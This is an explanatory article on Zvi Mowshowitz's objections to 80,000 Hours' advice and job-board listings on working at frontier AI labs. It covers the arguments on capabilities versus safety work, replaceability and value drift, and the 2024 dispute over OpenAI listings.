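# Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to 80,000 Hours' advice on jobs at frontier AI labs

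## What 80,000 Hours advised about jobs at AI labs

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In June 2023 it told readers who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe that a job at a frontier AI lab might be one of their best options for preventing one. Frontier AI labs are companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and also fears such a catastrophe, thinks the advice is very wrong. Mowshowitz objects to helping build the models in order to gain experience or influence, to trusting the word "safety" in a job title, and to sending applicants to OpenAI without telling them what to expect there. The objection does not apply to people who take a safety job at a lab after checking that it is real safety work.

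Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He offered "rogue journalist about AI" as a job description in *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. 80,000 Hours is a charity that publishes research, makes a podcast, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board. According to its recruiting page, *Work with us*, more than 10 million people have read its work, and more than 3,000 have told it that they significantly changed their career plans as a result.

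The 80,000 Hours job board is a selection of vacancies advertised by other organisations. 80,000 Hours lists a job because it may help solve a pressing problem directly or because it may give someone career capital, meaning the skills, connections, credentials and reputation that help them do more good later. Often both reasons apply. Staff normally spend less than a minute on a vacancy if they already know the organisation and the type of role. They say that a listing endorses the role and not the organisation, and that readers should take it as a positive signal and look into the employer themselves.

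Applicants need to know whether the reason to take a job is that the work itself reduces risk or that it builds career capital, because career capital is only useful if they later move on to other work. In an informal Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said they had not known that the job board mixed the two kinds of job, and that they thought this was important. The voters were whoever happened to see the poll, so the result is weak evidence about readers in general. By September 2023, 80,000 Hours had changed the board enough that the critic who ran the poll considered the complaint mostly resolved.

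### Capabilities work and safety work

Capabilities work makes AI models more powerful or more useful, for example by finding a cheaper way to train very large models. Safety work aims to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe, and it includes the work of a security engineer who stops thieves from copying a lab's models.

Many jobs fall between these examples. Researchers who get a language model to do what its users intend are doing alignment research, a branch of safety work, and they are also improving the product. Much of the argument about lab jobs is over how often safety work also improves the product, and whether its effect on safety or on the product is larger.

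The main dates are these:

- **June 2023:** 80,000 Hours publishes its career review of jobs at leading AI labs.
- **11 April 2024:** Wiblin and Harris (2024) release the podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, in which Mowshowitz attacks the charity's guidance.
- **July 2024:** Mowshowitz attacks the job board for listing OpenAI jobs without warnings.
- **August 2024:** The charity publishes a substantially revised review, after deciding in May to update it, as Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained.

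### The case for taking a job at a lab

Benjamin Hilton wrote 80,000 Hours' June 2023 review, *Should you work at a leading AI company?* The recommendation at the top was "it's complicated", but Hilton made a serious case for joining.

80,000 Hours' case for these jobs starts with what a lab could do if it were both careful and at the front of the field. It could run safety experiments on more advanced systems than any outsider has, and use early models, while they are still safe, to speed up safety research and strengthen security. It could build tests for dangerous abilities and credibly warn the world when its own models failed them. It could also share safety findings with rivals, or even buy a reckless one, and lobby governments for useful rules. Most of this requires a frontier model, or at least the standing that comes with having one. The lab therefore has to keep building powerful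 AI, and perhaps stay in the lead, while still giving safety enough weight, which 80,000 Hours called a tightrope. If a lab is actually careful and can manage this, people who help it succeed may be reducing risk even when their own work is ordinary engineering.

The career capital argument depends less on trusting the lab. A new graduate who joins a frontier lab learns from a strong team, meets influential people in the field, gains technical skills that are hard to get elsewhere, and leaves with a famous name on their CV. Junior employees also do little direct good or harm, so 80,000 Hours judged that career capital generally matters more than direct impact for people early in their careers. A lab job still has to be compared with the person's other options, since someone aiming at safety research might do better with a PhD.

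Many lab jobs can be defended more directly, because their main effect is probably to reduce risk. Hilton's examples were safety research and engineering, information security, and policy teams, which write a lab's internal rules on testing its models or work out what the lab should ask of governments. Labs often had too few people for the policy work.

Any employee might also have some influence. Hilton conceded that few people below the senior ranks will change a specific decision, but argued that a good employee can become part of an organisation's "conscience". Such an employee would raise concerns with colleagues and, if something seriously harmful is going on, organise internal complaints, go public or resign. This takes social skill, and an employee who argues badly for caution can leave colleagues less convinced than before. Hilton advised employees to spend nearly all their time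 doing the job well, since colleagues listen more to high performers.

### The charity's own reservations

80,000 Hours acknowledged that faster AI progress could be harmful, because the world has less time to prepare if dangerous systems arrive sooner. Hilton's best guess was that broadly advancing capabilities is "probably harmful" overall.

Hilton gave several reasons why some capabilities work might be an exception. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which lines of work will help safety. If the existing labs move quickly, less cautious ones may never get started. Some work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous. Slowing down could also backfire through what researchers call a hardware overhang. If AI research slows while chip makers carry on as before, computing power accumulates, and labs can scale their models very quickly once the research catches up.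 Progress would then be fastest when models were becoming dangerous, leaving little time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still safe. Hilton thought these points were real but weaker than the simple one about time.

In its review, 80,000 Hours argued that capabilities progress is probably harmful but that many capabilities jobs are fine, mostly because a junior engineer adds very little to the harm and may gain a lot. Hilton was openly unsure whether it is morally acceptable to do harmful work for a greater good. The charity guessed that it should sometimes recommend such jobs, but added that it could easily change its mind.

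Hilton named some jobs to avoid "unless you feel awesome about the company being a force for good". These included technical work that makes training very large models more efficient, and probably marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, which tend to add to hype. Hilton also advised some people to stay away from labs altogether: those who cannot follow strict security rules, those who could not afford to quit or could not bring themselves to, and those more easily swayed than most by incentives and social pressure. The charity suggested having enough savings to cover at least six to twelve months' living costs.

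The warning about social pressure matters more than its place in the review suggests. Surroundings and incentives can change a person's goals or beliefs without any argument, which is usually called value drift. Someone might join a lab worried about AI and come to worry less simply because their colleagues are less worried. The charity thought this danger was shrinking because the leading labs were taking the risks more seriously. But the career capital argument only works if people still want to reduce AI risk by the time they use their skills. If lab jobs often weaken that motive, those skills end up benefiting the lab instead.

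80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) more seriously than other companies, but beyond that it was "really not sure". Some of the people it consulted had strong opinions about which of the three was best, but they disagreed with each other. Readers therefore had to judge for themselves whether a lab was careful, which Hilton acknowledged was hard to do from outside.

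### Eleven answers to one question

The review drew on *Anonymous advice*, a survey by 80,000 Hours. The charity asked the 22 people it considered best informed, chosen partly for their range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and the charity published their answers without names. Counting votes would be pointless because the sample was small and the charity selected it. The reasoning in the answers is more useful, and some of it went into the review nearly unchanged. The "conscience" idea and the advice about high performers come from Expert 10, and the list of technical work to avoid closely follows Expert 6's answer.

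Expert 3 opposed capabilities work almost entirely, arguing that as long as capabilities are outpacing alignment, the work's main effect is to bring disaster nearer, and the chance to influence colleagues is trivial by comparison. Expert 3 also responded to the claim that alignment research has to wait for better models. Suppose a problem would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and 10 years with it. If humanity had only five years between the invention of AGI and catastrophe, it could solve half the problem in that time. At a steady pace, the other half would take ten years of work before AGI, and faster capabilities progress shortens the time available for that work. Expert 3's rule was not to advance capabilities, and to keep the work private if it was unavoidable.

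Expert 5 was angrier, but also practical about careers. They argued that no one had a plan for surviving AGI, so it was unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or get new entrants excited about the field. But they said AI jobs were widely available, and a person could take one at a company that was not pushing the frontier.

On the other side, Expert 10 thought that people in effective altruism, the movement to which 80,000 Hours belongs, worried too much about speeding up capabilities. Expert 10 considered this speedup bad, other things being equal, but thought that one engineer's contribution was usually small and that career capital or a stronger safety effort at the lab could easily outweigh it. Expert 8 noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add less than 0.02% to that number, while a risk-aware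 person who rises in the field might shape the norms of a whole organisation.

That figure treats researchers as interchangeable. Expert 9 described a small field in which the top researchers and engineers individually account for large amounts of the total progress. If that is right, the average is a poor guide to the effect of the people frontier labs most want to hire, though it may still be a fair guide for a junior hire. Expert 8 also noted that the calculation does not apply to big actors such as labs and funders. The effect of one extra engineer is the wrong measure for a careers charity with millions of readers, because its advice reaches all of them at once, even though few will ever get an offer from a frontier lab.

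Some experts who were otherwise open to lab jobs worried about value drift. Expert 1, who thought many early-career people should accept an offer, had noticed that staff at capabilities labs tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and attributed a significant part of this to motivated reasoning and conformity. This weakens the charity's reassurance, because a lab's staff can take AI risk seriously and still be too confident that they have it under control. Expert 4 would not have been surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and ended up thinking the risk was overblown. Expert 4 favoured capabilities jobs for building skills only if the person kept friends who worried about AI risk and kept reading about it. For lobbying a lab from inside, Expert 4 favoured very senior roles and advised against junior ones.

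### The first objections

80,000 Hours also posted the review on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI. One reader on the forum said that asking whether to work at a leading AI lab was getting close to asking whether to work for a leading oil company, or for the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10%. The same reader accused effective altruists of having already helped the big labs with "safety-washing", passing off ordinary or capabilities work as safety work to win trust. The reader thought effective altruists would do more good by pressuring the labs from outside.

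Hilton replied that greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons are harmful in a broad sense, whereas it was "pretty unclear" whether capabilities advances are. Hilton also argued that a careful lab had a good chance of greatly reducing the risk. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the review, where Hilton had called broad capabilities progress probably harmful. The reader answered that the labs should have to show that a careful project was possible at all.

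Another reader pressed the charity on which lab to join, since it told people to avoid certain jobs unless they felt very good about the lab but declined to say which labs deserved that confidence. Hilton agreed that a firmer view would help readers, but he did not have one. The same reader wondered whether it made sense to send people to several competing labs if the aim was to slow the whole field.

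That reader also described a common plan among engineers, which was to join a top lab, build technical skills, and push for safer decisions when it matters. Hilton thought the plan was reasonable for many people and many roles, mainly because a top lab is such a good place to learn, but was more sceptical about pushing for safer decisions.

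## Mowshowitz's case and Rob Wiblin's answers

In April 2024, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Mowshowitz whether people who worry about AI safety should take alignment jobs at the labs, and whether they should take any other job there. Mowshowitz said yes to alignment jobs, if the candidate has evaluated the lab and concluded that it does "legitimate safety work" that will not in effect end up as capabilities work. He was also open to someone taking a job at Anthropic, apparently not only in safety, provided they had talked to the staff, looked at what the staff actually do, and would walk out immediately if the company wanted something that was not good.

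Mowshowitz called it "indefensible and insane" for someone to join OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital, or to be a good influence on safety, while building something they think could kill everyone.

Wiblin replied that the charity's view was "it's complicated", which is still its overall view in Koehler's August 2024 review. He said the people it consults about careers usually agree to a reasonable extent, but on lab jobs they were "all across the map". Some whose advice it normally trusts thought it insane to turn down basically any role at a lab. Wiblin had no strong opinion of his own. Mowshowitz called himself a moderate because he knew reasonable people who would have nothing to do with the labs. He agreed that candidates should investigate and decide for themselves, but he objected to those who decide that frontier work is harmful and do it anyway.

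In February 2025, Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025) replayed this opening exchange without new comment in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*. They summarize Mowshowitz as opposing work at AI companies "except in some safety roles", which is accurate except that it leaves out Anthropic. His view of Anthropic may have improved since. The show notes for *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, a late 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, list working at Anthropic as a "net good idea", but an AI note-taking tool wrote them.

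### The premise

Mowshowitz said explicitly that his case depends on the premise that advancing the frontier of AI capabilities is bad. He said anyone who thinks such work at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic is good has "every right" to reject his picture of the world, in which case the objection fails.

80,000 Hours had already accepted a weak version of this objection in its 2023 review, which called broad capabilities progress "probably harmful". The two sides differ more over how much harm one employee does. The review treated a junior engineer's share as very small, while Mowshowitz described frontier capabilities jobs as the most destructive jobs anyone could have per unit of effort.

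He still wants the frontier to move more slowly. In August 2026, according to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he argued for limits on training runs and on the computing power available to unreleased models. He asked listeners to imagine being offered, in 2020, a much lower risk of catastrophe in exchange for using only models three months behind the frontier. He thought people should accept without hesitation, since they would get the same future three months later.

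### How much one recruit adds

Wiblin's main reason for thinking a capabilities job "at least not crazy" was that it could build career capital while adding proportionally little to capabilities research. A frontier lab is probably the fastest place to learn cutting-edge AI research. And if capabilities research has far more people and money than safety research, as people worried about AI have long complained, one more researcher raises capabilities effort by a much smaller percentage than the same person could later add to safety. Working at OpenAI for a few years and then switching to safety might therefore be worthwhile.

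Mowshowitz answered that this counts the wrong people, because most capabilities work is nowhere near the frontier. He said that OpenAI had fewer than 1,000 employees in all departments at the time, that only a fraction of them worked on GPT-5 and similar products, and that Anthropic and DeepMind were similar. He later used 2,000 as a round figure for everyone doing the dangerous work. One recruit among 2,000 is 0.05%, about three times the share that Expert 8 got by comparing one researcher with the authors at a large conference. In a hypothetical team of 200, one recruit would be 0.5%.

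Those percentages assume that the recruit makes the team bigger. Whether that is true depends on replaceability, the extent to which the lab would have hired someone equally good anyway. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less good who saves nine, so her choice saves one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie were instead an engineer who refused a job at a petrochemical company, another engineer would take it, and the company would emit about as much carbon dioxide as if she had accepted.

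Both examples assume a fixed number of jobs and a queue of good applicants. Mowshowitz thinks that frontier labs are instead short of talent, so they set a standard and hire nearly everyone they can get who meets it. In his view, a recruit who meets the standard speeds up the work and is "not driving anybody else away". He admitted that the labs could not absorb tens of thousands of such people.

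Mowshowitz offered this claim as his understanding and gave no hiring figures, and Wiblin did not dispute it. The claim is more plausible for experienced researchers than for jobs with many capable applicants. An applicant can try to find out which kind of job it is by asking whether the team would otherwise hire the runner-up or leave the post open.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different problem for people who defend taking a lab job by saying someone else would otherwise do it. This defence works only if they are no better at the job than that other person. The writer did not want humanity's future to depend on "my not being too good at my job".

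### One capabilities hire for one safety hire

Wiblin then asked whether the world would be better off if OpenAI added one person to its GPT-5 team and one person of equal ability to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI smarter than people. Mowshowitz saw no obvious answer and had not thought about it much, but guessed that this would be a bad trade. Wiblin was also unsure, but suspected that it would be a good one.

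An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. The lab has 400 people working on frontier capabilities and 40 on safety, the whole safety field has 800 people, and the leading labs together have 1,200 on capabilities. The example assumes that a 1% increase in safety effort exactly offsets a 1% increase in capabilities effort. If a recruit is replaceable, the replacement would have been 90% as good, so the recruit adds only a tenth of a person's work.

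| Safety pool | Capabilities pool | Replaceable recruits | Capabilities gain | Safety gain | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's team (40) | Lab's team (400) | Neither | 0.25% | 2.5% | Good |
| Whole field (800) | Lab's team (400) | Neither | 0.25% | 0.125% | Bad |
| Whole field (800) | Lab's team (400) | Capabilities only | 0.025% | 0.125% | Good |
| Whole field (800) | Lab's team (400) | Both | 0.025% | 0.0125% | Bad |
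| Whole field (800) | All leading labs (1,200) | Neither | 0.083% | 0.125% | Good |

Mowshowitz's reasoning fits the second row. He said that OpenAI's alignment team is part of a larger pool of cooperating researchers, while its capabilities team leads the field more or less alone. Wiblin gave no reason for his guess, but his earlier point about proportions fits the first row.

Much therefore depends on whether it is right to count safety researchers across the whole field but capabilities researchers only within a single team. Safety researchers at different labs build on each other's published work, and labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities methods secret. But if rivals soon copy the leader's methods, capabilities researchers should also be counted across more than one team, and the last row is closer to the truth.

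Replaceability affects the comparison only if it differs between the two jobs. Wiblin set it aside in his question by assuming that both teams really grow. If Mowshowitz is right that labs hire everyone above the bar, and they hire safety researchers the same way, each safety recruit also makes the team one person larger. His hiring argument then strengthens the case for the safety jobs he accepts.

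The assumption that 1% offsets 1% matters as much as the headcounts. Expert 1 in 80,000 Hours' survey would probably have been less open to lab jobs if a month of faster capabilities did much more harm than a month of faster alignment research did good. If the harm were ten times the good, even the first row would only break even.

The career plan Wiblin defended is also riskier than the trade, because the same person does the capabilities job now and the safety job later. Mowshowitz pointed out that this person may no longer want to switch, may not find a post where they can do meaningful safety work, and will contribute less by then because the field will have grown. If there is a 60% chance that they still want to switch and a 50% chance that they then get a useful post, only 30% of the expected safety gain is left. The first row is still clearly good, at 0.75% against 0.25%, but the last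 becomes bad, at about 0.04% against 0.08%.

### Value drift

Mowshowitz expects a few years at a lab to change people far more than they foresee. Employees absorb the company's culture, hold stock options, spend their days trying to make the models better, and work with people who are enthusiastic about doing so. He had written a book-length series, *Immoral Mazes*, about how long careers in large organisations affect people. He said some of it might not apply to a company as new as OpenAI, but that people who leave after three years have very often changed.

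Wiblin largely agreed. He thought that people underestimate how much their colleagues will influence them, and that those with a minority view gradually lose heart.

It is reasonable to fear that working at a lab changes people's values, but neither Mowshowitz nor Wiblin had data on how often this happens. If a lab's staff are relaxed about AI risk, the job may have changed their minds, or worried people may have stayed away.

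MacAskill considered a similar danger for people who take lucrative jobs in order to give the money away. He suggested that they announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or even sign a legally binding deed to donate. These measures work better for donations than for a career in safety, because a deed cannot make someone go on believing that AI is dangerous. A banker who donates every year has also done some good even if she stops after five years, whereas a researcher who plans to switch to safety later has done none of the promised good by then.

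### Doing harm now in order to do good later

Mowshowitz would have objected even if the person were certain to switch. "That's just not how morality works," he said, and compared the plan to working for the tobacco company Philip Morris now in order to do good later. When Wiblin restated this as a strict prohibition, Mowshowitz softened it, saying he would not rule out every job that does any harm. He was asking people not to get their career capital by joining the roughly 2,000 people doing the most destructive work, which he called "a very, very small ask".

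He distinguished two ways of making up for harm. Someone who flies on executive jets and buys carbon offsets is paying for the damage as it happens, which he thought acceptable. Someone who takes private jets to succeed in business, and plans to become a climate advocate after making a trillion dollars, has not yet offset any of the damage. A capabilities job taken for career capital is like the second case.

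Wiblin was sympathetic to the argument and had expected to hear it more often. He thought it good that people usually reason this way about careers, since the alternative would excuse terrible things. As a counterexample, he mentioned hearing of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming, learned how the industry thinks, and then used that knowledge at an advocacy organisation. He did not know whether this was a good idea, but could not dismiss it outright.

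Mowshowitz found it sickening to imagine being the advocate in the example, who would make torture more profitable in order to understand torturers. He could understand going undercover to photograph what happens. He conceded that the plan in the example might even be right "in some situations" for someone confident of sticking to it. His objection then rests partly on value drift again and partly on a revulsion that Wiblin shared but did not treat as decisive.

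80,000 Hours' published ethics are closer to Mowshowitz's position than the conversation suggests. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even for the greater good, and says this probably rules out jobs such as factory farming and marketing for smoking. It allows exceptions when the benefits are very large, roughly 100 times the harm or more. Below that threshold, it advises readers to consider whether the harm is a means to the good result, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust.

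A lab job gets a mixed result on this test. The harm would be a side effect, and the charity accepts some harmful side effects when the benefits are only two to five times as large. But people outside the labs have not consented to the risk, and 80,000 Hours urges special caution when the person deciding stands to gain money, status or influence, as a lab recruit does. Someone who shares Mowshowitz's premise would therefore find it hard to justify the job under the charity's rule, unless one employee's share of the harm is too small to count as significant, which depends on the disputed numbers.

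MacAskill uses replaceability to defend some morally controversial jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the same harm. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jewish workers. But Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly. A lab employee who wants career capital has to do the job well, and if Mowshowitz is right about hiring, nobody else would have done that extra work.

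Another objection applies even to a replaceable worker. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If George refuses, a more zealous person will take the job. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill accepts this for George but denies that it covers everyone in a controversial job. He points to Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to fund Karl Marx. Engels funded Marx while still working there, so his case is closer to the carbon offsets than to the promise of later advocacy.

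### Whether a lab is the place to learn

Wiblin assumed that avoiding the frontier labs would mean a large loss of career capital. Mowshowitz replied that people also learn a lot about AI at almost any other company building something with it, and that such companies contribute "orders of magnitude less" to the danger. He admitted that people learn more and faster at a frontier lab.

He was more dismissive of reputation. He argued that people with real skills who can build and ship things will get into the right places, and said he had acquired his own career capital by accident. His career as an independent writer is weak evidence about how research organisations hire. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* has a better argument for some applicants, which is that anyone a frontier lab would hire as a machine-learning researcher is probably already good enough to do high-quality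 research elsewhere. This doesn't apply to junior engineers who still need training, and Expert 1 thought that for them the skills gained probably outweigh the harm.

### Changing a lab from inside

Wiblin next raised an argument that he was sceptical of. If everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses to join the labs, the labs will employ only people who do not worry about it, and staff can influence what a lab does. When OpenAI's board clashed with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, employees who disagreed with the board were willing to leave, which may have greatly influenced what the company did next.

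Mowshowitz compared this to joining a factory farm to argue for slightly bigger cages. Wiblin thought the comparison was imperfect, because nobody really knows how dangerous AI is and people in the field may change their minds as evidence arrives. Mowshowitz granted that this made the plan "marginally less crazy".

He also doubted that colleagues would listen. To him, someone who helps build AGI every day while warning that it could kill everyone looks like a hypocrite, and he would not believe them. Expert 3 similarly worried that when people concerned about the risks take capabilities jobs, they weaken the message they could send by refusing together. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that nobody would hear the warning at all, because employees moderate their views and wait for the right moment, and "your moment never comes". Wiblin agreed that most people would be too intimidated to speak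 up, but he still thought that someone in the right position might have an effect.

The OpenAI example does not help a lone dissenter much. The staff had power because a great many of them were ready to leave together.

Expert 11 in the 80,000 Hours survey described a different kind of influence, that of building enough trust between the leading labs for them to agree on safety rules. On this view, a capabilities job is worthwhile if the employee can, without deception, reduce by about one percentage point the probability that one lab assigns to another betraying it. Expert 11 thought a reduction of 0.1 percentage points might be too small. The employee would not have to convince colleagues that their work is wrong, so the charge of hypocrisy has less force. But few employees could measure such an effect, and Expert 11 advised people who cannot judge it to avoid capabilities research.

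### Unused computing power

Some people who fear AI catastrophe doubt that extra capabilities researchers make things worse. Wiblin cited the hardware overhang argument, one of the points in Hilton's review. The argument relies on the assumption that computing power grows independently of software progress. Wiblin found it "too cute by half", but knew thoughtful people who believed it.

Mowshowitz gave it some weight but made two objections. First, the supply of chips depends partly on software, because better models make computing power more valuable, which attracts investment and leads companies to produce more of it. Researchers also build up detailed expertise, so faster progress now makes later progress faster too. Second, people who really thought that only hardware mattered would be trying to slow hardware down, and he asked why they were working at OpenAI instead.

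Wiblin liked the second point but noted that the chip industry is enormous and that one person could hardly slow it. That is fair, since failing to slow hardware does not show that someone is insincere about the overhang. The first objection is stronger because it applies to the mechanism behind the overhang argument. Expert 6 described a version of the argument that partly avoids this objection, in which spending more on large models now leaves less room for a sudden rise in spending near AGI, but expected such spending to involve some of the research that brings AGI closer.

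Wiblin also passed on a view he attributed to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that slowing the whole field would be good but slowing it a little in one place may not achieve much. He also mentioned the claim that safety research needs models closer to the dangerous ones, as shown by how much faster alignment has progressed recently. Mowshowitz said that people cannot claim both that progress must wait for better models and that they are already making good progress. But the two claims are consistent if the recent progress came from better models. Expert 3's argument about problems that take years to solve is a better answer to the claim that safety research needs more advanced models.

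### How far the case reaches safety jobs

The moral objection and the charge of hypocrisy apply to people who do harm by advancing capabilities, not to researchers whose work actually reduces risk. The concern about value drift also applies to safety staff, because they have the same employer, the same stock options and many of the same colleagues as capabilities staff. Expert 1 said they would be most excited by an alignment researcher who spends some time at labs and some time outside them.

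Safety staff also depend on what the lab does with their results. Earlier in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin and Mowshowitz discussed the plan of Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment, to have AI systems do alignment research. Wiblin recalled Leike conceding that such systems would probably be just as good at making AI more powerful. Leike expected them to arrive anyway, and wanted to be ready to direct as much of their work as possible to alignment. Mowshowitz thought the research worth doing "if and only if" the lab then made good decisions. If the lab gave alignment too few resources, or if alignment proved harder than capabilities, the research could backfire even if it succeeded.

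This makes his own exception harder to defend, because a candidate who checks what a safety team does today still can't check what the company will do with its findings in three years. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further than Mowshowitz and advises against safety jobs at frontier labs too, partly because a lab will use any result that helps capabilities and may forbid researchers to take important alignment findings elsewhere. A reader quoted Mowshowitz in support, but added that Mowshowitz had been talking about capabilities work, not alignment.

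## The dispute over OpenAI jobs on the job board

Before Mowshowitz complained about the job board, Remmelt Ellen emailed 80,000 Hours in May 2023 about the OpenAI and Anthropic vacancies it listed under AI safety. Some had no obvious connection to safety, such as OpenAI's openings for an IT support engineer and a full-stack software engineer, and Anthropic's for a product manager to prototype new services. Ellen also objected that the board didn't warn applicants about either company's past behaviour, while a line at the top described every vacancy as handpicked to help solve the world's most pressing problems. Staff took down the software engineering job, which looked closer to capabilities work than the advertisement they had first seen, but they continued to list similar jobs.

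Remmelt Ellen (2024) published the email nine months later in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*. Hilton replied the same day. He disagreed that safety research at the labs does net harm, and added that a lab job, even in a non-safety role, could be "the best career step for some of our readers". He wrote that this was the core reason the board listed these jobs.

Hilton had defended the listings by pointing to the charity's review, and Ellen asked whether the charity knew how many people read it before they clicked through to apply. A few days later Conor Barnes, who runs the board, reported that the links from the labs' descriptions to the review had accidentally disappeared some weeks earlier, and that nobody at the charity had noticed. Barnes restored them and removed an Anthropic job for a prompt engineer and librarian.

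### What OpenAI had done by July 2024

That spring, several senior members of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, complaining of a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but, according to Koehler, reportedly never gave them access to it.

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI ended this practice after a public outcry. People who left before 2024 and said nothing may have been protecting their equity, so their silence is harder to interpret.

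Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, also cited Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Sam Altman had given it false information about the company's safety processes.

The agreements are the best established of these facts, since OpenAI changed its practice once they became public. The claim about computing power comes from reports of an internal dispute, and Toner was one party to a bitter fight. The resignations are certain, but people read too much into them. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the whole safety team had quit, then had to correct the claim. Raemon named Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo as former employees who had publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, but was not confident that either wanted all their former colleagues to leave.

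### Raemon's request and Barnes's reply

Raemon published the post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong on 3 July 2024. He wanted 80,000 Hours and similar organisations to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. He would have dropped Anthropic's jobs too, but thought the case for that was less clear.

Raemon accepted that someone might do good at OpenAI if they knew the company well, had a plan for dealing with its culture, and could keep their own judgement under pressure. He thought these skills so rare that working there was worth discussing only for about the top 0.5% of effective altruists, and he expected those people to find such jobs without a job board. He did not object to 80,000 Hours keeping its review online, because a long article about how to decide does not push people towards a company the way a job listing does.

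He also said he would reassess OpenAI if Altman left. He would do so to a lesser degree if senior leaders admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable, and could say what evidence would make them change their plans for building larger models. A new safety team would not be enough to persuade him, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good.

Barnes answered within two hours. He conceded that OpenAI had been manipulative, and he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer, and he thought someone could still do important work at a bad company. After the news stories that spring, he had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The job cards, which describe each vacancy and its employer, linked to the charity's review.

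Barnes's best example was security. He argued that even a reckless company does not want competitors to get its models, and that the world is better off if the models don't leak. This argument is strong because it requires no trust in OpenAI's motives. Raemon had written that finding good security staff should be OpenAI's problem, but he accepted that Barnes's position was reasonable and stopped arguing about security jobs.

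Safety research depends much more on the employer. Researchers need computing power, and OpenAI had apparently just withheld it from its Superalignment team. Rebecca, a forum commenter, pointed out that new recruits might be unable to do even the basics of the job. They would not build much career capital either if they had to spend their time finding allies inside the company. Barnes thought the jobs were worth filling even if safety staff had little political power there.

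Another commenter, Elizabeth, asked what good the listing did. OpenAI is the best-known AI company in the world, so anyone qualified for its safety teams already knows that they exist. Jeff Kaufman, who defended the board's general approach, was not convinced that the listing would improve anyone's plans, and concluded that it did little good or harm. If he is right, even a small risk of misleading people is a reason to remove it. Elizabeth made an exception for security specialists, who might never think of applying to an AI lab. Both arguments are therefore weaker against the security listings than against the research ones.

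### Mowshowitz's charge and the wording on the card

On 11 July, Mowshowitz complained in a short paragraph of his weekly newsletter, *AI #72*, that 80,000 Hours still listed OpenAI jobs without warning readers about the company's safety record, its broken promises or its treatment of employees. He called this "a severe missing stair problem", a term for a known hazard that insiders avoid but newcomers haven't been told about.

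Mowshowitz called on the charity to fix this, and a proper warning would have met his complaint as he stated it. Raemon had considered a warning and thought it inadequate for OpenAI. Their disagreement is consistent with what Mowshowitz had said on the podcast, where he accepted safety jobs for people who had investigated the lab first. A warning makes applicants more likely to investigate, because it tells them there is a problem.

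A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* also called the listings a missing stair issue. Someone replied that few people good enough for an OpenAI safety job would be unaware of what had happened there. Such people probably did know about the resignations, which were big news in the field. But they might not have known that the company had threatened people's equity, which a job applicant would want to know.

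Barnes changed the description of OpenAI on the job card twice that summer:

| Version | Other OpenAI jobs | Link to the review | OpenAI's safety record | Treatment of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | No comment | For "considerations" about lab work | A mention of news stories about its safety work | No comment |
| 5 July | Not necessarily recommended | For "considerations" about lab work | No comment | No comment |
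| 8 August | Not necessarily recommended | For "concerns about doing harm" | No comment | A note about "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices", with a news link |

Mowshowitz's description was therefore accurate when he published it. The 5 July version made it clearer that the charity was not recommending OpenAI jobs in general, but it also removed the only hint that something had gone wrong. In August Barnes addressed one of Mowshowitz's three points, the treatment of employees. Readers still had to open the review to learn about the broken promise or the resignations.

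Barnes kept the text short because he feared that people would skip anything longer. Two commenters on the forum had suggested fuller versions. Owen Cotton-Barratt's draft credited OpenAI with an interest in safety, then mentioned the former employees' concerns, the missing resources and the pressure on people who left. The draft was only a few sentences long but would have covered everything Mowshowitz asked for. Habryka thought the draft was too soft, and wanted the charity to compare the job to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm the company does.

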